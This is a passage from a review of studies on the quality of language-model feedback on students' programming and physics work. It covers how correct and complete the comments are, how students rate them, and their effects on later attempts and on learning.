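Most studies measure whether everything in a comment is true (*correctness*) and whether it covers every error (*completeness*). A comment can do well on one and badly on the other. The comment about dividing by zero is correct but only half complete, because it names one real fault in a program that has two. A comment that listed ten possible faults might be complete but mostly false.

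*Specificity* is how closely a comment refers to the student's own work. "Check your variables" applies to almost any faulty program and wouldn't help a student find the specific error. *Tone* covers whether the comment is encouraging and suits a beginner. Researchers can also measure the *effect on the next attempt*, meaning whether the student's next version is better.

Results depend heavily on what counts as a good comment. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which proposes a rubric for feedback, describes a check in which two instructors read 30 model-written explanations of logic errors in beginners' programs. Of these, 28 (93%) named at least one real error, but only 10 (33%) were completely correct with nothing missing. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) counts a comment as correct if it contains correct information that can help with debugging. The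 comment about dividing by zero would meet that standard.

### Comments on beginners' programs

Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, used a stricter standard. GPT-4 Turbo commented three times on each of 55 Java programs by first-year students at LMU Munich, and the researchers checked all 165 comments by hand. The students' assignments were to print odd numbers with a simple loop or to write a queue, a list that releases its oldest item first. Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, repeated the check on the same programs with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Jacobs and Jaschke (2024), in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*, checked 137 comments that the original GPT-4 wrote for students at the University of Siegen.

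| Model | Correct and complete | Something false | Code in the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 40% | 80% (a full solution) |
| GPT-4 | Not measured, but 62% named every error | 12% gave wrong advice, 6% invented an error | 3% (more than one line) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 88% (a full solution) |

These figures are out of date. GPT-3.5 reached 31% on the Munich programs, GPT-4 Turbo later reached 52%, and far stronger models have since replaced all of them. Newer models don't always write better comments, though. The Llama model is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but much smaller, and 14% of its comments contained only false corrections, including one that told the student to write the class "in font size 12".

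GPT-4 Turbo's suggested changes led to a working program in all but two cases, even though 40% of its comments contained something false. In one comment, it found and corrected the faulty part of a queue program but described the error as reading past the end of an array. The program was actually trying to use an object that didn't exist. A student who pasted in the correction would have a working program but misunderstand what had been wrong with it.

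The models also criticised correct programs. More than half of the loop programs had no errors, but GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 68% of these as correct, and Llama 17%. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included the instruction to "find all kinds of errors" but no mention that there might be none.

GPT-4's comments at Siegen seldom contained code, probably because the prompt prohibited it several times. But Jacobs and Jaschke counted only passages longer than one line, so they would have missed a comment that gave away a one-line answer such as `total = 0`. They also report that 87% of comments named at least one real error, but their counts, 113 of 137, come to 82%.

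All eight invented errors at Siegen came from one exercise, on compound interest. Its automatic tests compared answers to twelve decimal places and rejected correct programs that rounded differently. GPT-4 received the correct programs with reports of failed tests, and it explained the failures by describing faults that weren't there. The Durham models made a similar mistake when they marked correct physics answers against a false solution. Tests can also improve comments. Jacobs and Jaschke describe a method by Phung and colleagues in which one model writes a comment and a weaker model, acting as the student, tries to repair the program with it. If the program still fails the tests, the first model can revise its comment.

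### Newer checks

Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, report much better comments. In autumn 2025, GPT-4o mini gave short hints to students in a Python course at an American university. Of 442 hints, 92.5% were helpful, 5.4% were vague and 2.0% were incorrect. The task was easier than in Munich because the model only had to point out one important issue, without giving code, so a hint could count as helpful without being complete.

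The judge was another language model, GPT-4.1, and the paper reports no human check of its judgments. Such judges can be unreliable. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes Stahl and colleagues' study of essay feedback, in which ratings by the language model Mistral had an average correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings, and those by Llama 2 hardly correlated with them.

In the Python course, GPT-4o mini also wrote test cases, which could be checked by running them instead of relying on someone's judgement. Each consisted of an input that should make the student's program fail and the output a correct program would give. Of these test cases, 66% worked as intended, 24% were wrong because even the reference solution failed them, and 10% exposed no error. Calculating an exact output may be harder than describing a fault, so the hints were not necessarily wrong as often.

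Preventing language models from giving away solutions may have become easier. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026), a filter found code that exactly matched the reference solution in only 16 of 544 messages. However, this kind of filter would miss a solution that had a renamed variable or was explained in words.

None of these checks used a leading model from 2026. Such models successfully found planted errors in *TrussTutor-Bench*, which suggests that they would miss the main error much less often than GPT-4 did. However, that study did not test their explanations.

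### Comments on physics answers

In a physics study by Wan and Chen (2024), summarised in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, GPT-3.5 commented on students' written answers to a conceptual question. Four student researchers compared the model's comments with human ones on 16 answers, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally for correctness and found the model's more useful. Four instructors then read the model's comments on another 65 answers and judged that about 70% needed minor changes or none. The instructors had no human comments for comparison, and their standard, whether they would be willing to send a comment, was looser than the line-by-line check in Munich.

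In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), ten high-school physics teachers and an AI system commented on the same ten flawed answers, and three expert teachers rated the comments without knowing their source. Ratings of the teachers' and the AI's comments did not differ significantly. But the paper gives no scores for this comparison, and a test with only ten answers could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

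Expert ratings like these can show whether a comment is true and sensible, but not whether a student will understand it or act on it.

### What students think of the comments

Students generally like feedback from language models. In *Evaluating adaptive and generative AI-based feedback and recommendations* (2026), students using a programming practice system rated GPT-4's comments about 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness. In the physics study, students voluntarily gave 112 ratings, of which 73% were "very helpful" and 2% were "not helpful".

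Students can rate comments highly even when the comments are inaccurate. At Siegen, the interest exercise had by far the worst comments. Only 51% of them named every error, and all the invented errors occurred on this exercise. Yet students gave these comments the highest average rating, 6.3 out of 7. On the other two exercises, 92% and 87% of the comments named every error, and the average ratings were 5.4 and 4.8.

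The way Jacobs and Jaschke collected the ratings partly explains this. Students had to rate each comment before continuing, and four students with more than 100 ratings each nearly always gave the top mark to get past the question. Without those four, the average for the whole course fell from 5.54 to 5.05. Students may also be unable to spot an invented error, since someone who knew the program was right would have had little reason to ask for help.

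Knowing who wrote the feedback also changes how students rate it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated human and AI comments before and after learning the source. They rated the AI comments lower afterwards, especially on how genuine they seemed. They also considered the human providers more credible. A trial that hides the source may therefore overestimate how well students will receive the same comments in a course that labels them.

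When students don't know who or what wrote the comments, results vary between studies. In Er and colleagues' study of a Java course, students found the instructor's comments more useful than GPT-4's and improved their programs more after reading them. In a German seminar for trainee teachers, students rated a teacher's comments and Llama 3's about equally. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of academic writing in which students rejected more than 40% of the AI comments and less than 20% of the instructors'.

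In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), computer science students praised AI comments for their clear structure and concrete next steps, and valued human comments for being specific and personal. In *From Self-Crafted to Engineered Prompts*, Sirnoorkar and Rebello asked about 1,200 introductory physics students to compare AI comments from three types of prompt, including prompts the students had written. An overwhelming majority preferred the comments from prompts that followed established techniques. These preferences can help a department choose between prompts, but they don't show which comments help students learn more physics.

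People can prefer one kind of feedback but perform better with another. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Santos and colleagues in which programmers preferred GPT-4o's ordinary explanations of error messages but fixed the errors faster with explanations from a model given further training.

### The next attempt

Comments appear to help some students finish the exercise they are working on. In Heickal and Lan's study of 215 students and 6,693 submissions, students who failed an attempt were randomly given an AI hint, an AI test case or only the usual pass or fail results. The next submission passed more tests 34.5% of the time after a hint and 31.4% of the time without AI feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. But the odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.3 times as high with hints. The test cases had no clear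 effect.

The paper describes this as making success "more than twice" as likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 80% of students would solve a problem without hints, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of success. Heickal and Lan treat the result as an association, because only students whose programs failed could receive a hint.

Mihaylova and colleagues studied comments from a language model in a live web development course. The model was o3-mini in autumn 2025, GPT-5-mini in early 2026 and GPT-5.5 that summer. Some comments dealt with a single issue, and others gave a fuller diagnosis. With o3-mini, the odds that the next submission would be correct were about 29% higher after a single-issue comment and 52% higher after a diagnosis. With GPT-5-mini only the single-issue comments had a clear benefit, and with GPT-5.5 only the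 diagnoses did. Students were no more likely to eventually solve an exercise in any of the three periods.

These results can't show whether newer models write more useful comments, because the students, prompts and rules for receiving feedback changed along with the model. The analysis for GPT-5.5 also included only 227 comments.

For every additional 205 characters in a comment, the odds that the next submission would be correct were about half as high. Length may not be the cause, because a program with several faults tends to get a longer comment and is also harder to fix. The analysis allowed for differences between students and exercises but not for how faulty each program was, so Mihaylova and colleagues recommend an experiment on comment length.

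### Learning without the help

A student may fix a program by following a comment and still be unable to write the next program alone. To detect learning, researchers have to test students later without the help. Several studies have done this, including Lu and colleagues' trial in an economics course and three others that Mihaylova and colleagues or Dai and colleagues summarise.

| Study | With help | Later, without it |
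|---|---|---|
| Hints from a GPT model in a programming class | Better results, and many students rated the hints useful | On eight tasks, less success at first but faster solutions |
| AI code generator, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 | Better results when writing code | No significant difference, either immediately or a week later |
| Two GPT-4 tutors, about 1,000 high-school students | Better results in practice sessions | Worse results with the standard tutor, but not with one designed to protect learning |
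| AI suggestions to teaching assistants, 354 economics students | Better revised essays | No significant difference on a test |

The code generator and the tutors did more than comment on finished work, so their results apply less directly to feedback. The economics trial is the best test of written comments, although it is outside science and computing. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive comments either from teaching assistants working alone or from teaching assistants who could accept, edit or ignore a model's suggestions. Revised essays were half a standard deviation better in the group whose assistants had the suggestions, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

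The test scores showed no such gain. Each suggestion addressed one item in the essay's rubric, so students may have learned what that essay lacked without understanding the economics better. Students who wrote better revisions tended to score higher on the test, but stronger students would probably do better at both.

For programming, the evidence on later work is harder to interpret. Mihaylova and colleagues compared how students did on final project steps without AI comments during the period when the web development course used GPT-5-mini. Students who had already received comments in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of these steps, compared with 98.1% for those who had not. The comments probably reached more of the students who were struggling, which could explain the gap. Students had to opt in and then received a comment only after a mistake, and those who later received comments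 had already needed more attempts on project steps they began before their first comment.

Dai and colleagues ran two five-week randomised trials in physics at a high school in south-west China. In the first, students reported their homework errors and got the same problems again two and seven days later. One group also got AI hints and workbook answers, another got workbook answers alone, and a third got no extra material. In the second trial, students could request AI help, and either they or the system chose the help. The table gives the effects on the school's final exam in standard deviations, compared with students who received nothing. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

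| Help | All students | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hints and workbook answers | 0.21 | 0.67* | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Workbook answers alone | 0.05 | 0.74 | −0.54* | −0.04 |
| AI help, student chooses | 0.03 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.38* |
| AI help, system chooses | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

No form of help had a significant effect on students as a whole. The 95% interval for the AI hints runs from about −0.09 to 0.51, so the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

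The gain among the weakest students, which the abstract emphasises, comes from comparing 13 students who had hints with 10 who had no materials. Workbook answers alone had an effect at least as large, so extra practice may have mattered more than the hints. The evidence for hints is stronger in the middle third, where students who had both hints and workbook answers did significantly better than those who had only the answers. In the second trial, the gain appeared among the strongest students instead. This may be because the help was different, but groups this small can also produce such a reversal by chance.

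Fewer than half of the students in the second trial used the help. The exam results therefore measure the effect of offering help, which could be smaller than its effect on the students who used it. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, also describe students' uptake of AI feedback as limited.

Dai and colleagues also used questionnaires to ask how well students managed their own learning. Among the strongest third of students in the first trial, these scores fell by 0.48 standard deviations with the AI hints and by 0.97 with only the workbook answers, so the fall with the hints does not by itself show that students had come to depend on AI.
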